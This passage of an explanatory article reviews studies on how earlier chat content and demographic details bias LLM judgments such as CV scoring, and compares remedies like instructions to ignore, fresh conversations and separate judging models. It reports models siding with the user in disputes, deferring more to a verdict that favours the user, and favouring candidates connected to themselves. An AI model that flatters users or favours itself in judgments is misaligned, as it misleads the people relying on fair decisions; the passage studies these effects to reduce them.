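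Most of these changes were presumably legitimate uses of earlier information. To isolate spillover, the company should remove only the political turns and keep the hiring criteria. If the user asked for a speech against immigration, set out the criteria and then pasted a CV, the replay would drop the speech and the request for it. Replacing them with a neutral speech of equal length is better still, because it keeps the conversation's structure. Length itself may matter little, since in 264 conversations Li and colleagues got almost the same result from a one-word filler as from one that matched the original reply's length.

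Even a careful replay can only show that the speech mattered. To test whether its politics mattered, the company would have to insert a speech for the other side and compare the results. It also has to decide what to do with the model's replies that came after the speech, since they may have picked up its slant. Li and colleagues had the model generate new replies but kept the user's original messages. In a real conversation, the user might have responded differently to the new replies.

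### Instructions to ignore the earlier text

The easiest remedy to apply is a sentence telling the model to disregard what it wrote or read earlier. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (Christian and Mazor, 2026) tested such sentences on decisions like approving a loan, using 65 scenarios that differed only in the person's race and gender. It compared each answer with the model's answer when the scenario mentioned neither. The table shows the average distance between the two in log-odds, where 0 would mean the model answered as if it had never seen the person's race or gender.

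| Instruction | Qwen2.5 7B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| Do not discriminate | 2.48 | 4.85 |
| Ignore race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| Answer as if you didn't know them | 5.46 | 9.24 |
| Answer only from a rewritten version without them | 3.81 | 7.25 |

A distance of 1.34 would raise a model's chance of answering "yes" from 50% to 79%. Every instruction moved the answers further from the blind ones. Part of the extra distance may come from the added text itself, which can make a model more or less likely to say "yes" to everyone. Some instructions did reduce the average gaps between groups, but a model that treats groups more equally can still decide an individual's case differently than it would have without the information.

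Christian and Mazor also had the models take sides in 60 disputes, such as one between flatmates about washing up. Both models favoured whichever side the user was on. Telling GPT-4.1 not to be sycophantic made it favour the other side.

*Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) also reports that models favoured job candidates connected with the model itself, and that telling them to be "neutral and unbiased" made almost no difference in five of six studies. Ren and colleagues found that statements of neutrality often failed, but that an instruction worked better if it limited the persona's scope and gave the model an ordinary default to choose. This instruction reduced unwanted shifts in all eight commercial models they tested. Over ten-turn dialogues, however, only three kept the shifts very small at every turn while still following the persona where it was relevant. The default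 also works by giving the model a preference, so it doesn't help when the aim is an unbiased score.

None of these experiments used a political essay finished earlier in the conversation. Telling a model to ignore such an essay may work better than telling it to ignore a fact about the applicant it is judging. The instruction is easy to add, but there is no reason to rely on it until someone tests it.

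### Fresh conversations and separate judges

Temkit recommends starting a fresh conversation for each item, which removes the earlier turns so they can't affect the answer. But this can also remove useful context. Huang and colleagues tested four models, including GPT-5.2, and found that deleting the whole history clearly made answers worse, while keeping only the last exchange often worked as well as keeping everything. Keeping the user's messages and reducing each of the model's earlier replies to one sentence worked best.

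Less conversation history can even improve a model's performance, though not for every model or task. In *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026), GPT-4o mini and Mistral 7B did worse on the last step of a task when their own earlier replies stayed in the conversation. But in the experiment by Li and colleagues, removing earlier replies lowered DeepSeek V3.2's average score by 0.149 and made most of the models they tested worse at coding. A fresh conversation suits CV scoring because the job description, criteria and CV can all go into one message.

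A company that screens applicants inside a larger chat product can get the same benefit by sending each CV to a separate judging model that isn't given the chat. Christian and Mazor tested a similar setup by letting a model consult a copy of itself that hadn't been given the person's race and gender. With the copy's answer available, the model's final decisions were closer to those made without race and gender than they were under any instruction, and they showed no significant bias for or against any group.

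In their results, GPT-4.1 left gendered pronouns in 33% of the requests it wrote to its copy after being told to ignore race and gender. Ordinary software should therefore copy the CV and criteria to the separate judge, since a summary written by the chat model could carry over the political slant. In the disputes, GPT-4.1 followed its copy's verdict 83% of the time when the verdict favoured the user but 76% when it didn't. Letting the judge's score stand prevents the chat model from favouring the user in this way.

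Using a different company's model as the judge may help, but this is only a reasonable guess. That model might have different biases, and the experiment suggests that a copy of the same model is enough if it doesn't see the irrelevant text.

Switching memory off keeps stored notes about a user's politics out of the model's context. The Princeton audit found that memory had a small effect on the slant of election answers, but it is unknown whether switching it off changes CV scores. Switching memory off also doesn't remove a political essay from earlier in the same chat. Users who want a judgment made without this context can turn memory off, clear any custom instructions that mention their politics, and start a new chat.

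| Remedy | Measured so far | Only a guess for political spillover |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh conversation | Removes earlier turns; harms answers that need them | How much spillover there was to remove |
| Separate judge | A copy without the information gave nearly unbiased decisions | Whether a different model does better |
| Memory off | Slightly less slant towards the user's party in election answers | Any effect on unrelated tasks |
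| Instruction to ignore | Often failed and sometimes backfired | Whether it works better for a finished essay |

For companies that judge many items in one conversation to save money, Temkit suggests mixing items that should get a "yes" with items that should get a "no". This is a weak substitute for separate conversations, since a balanced history still shifted verdicts by 10 points. Activation editing worked in the hiring experiments, but only companies that run an open model themselves can use it.

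After applying any remedy, a team should repeat the original test and check that useful context still affects the model's answers. Ren and colleagues counted a fix as successful only if the persona kept at least 90% of its influence on the questions where it was supposed to matter. In hiring, the equivalent check is whether the model still applies a requirement that the recruiter set earlier in the chat, such as a valid driving licence.
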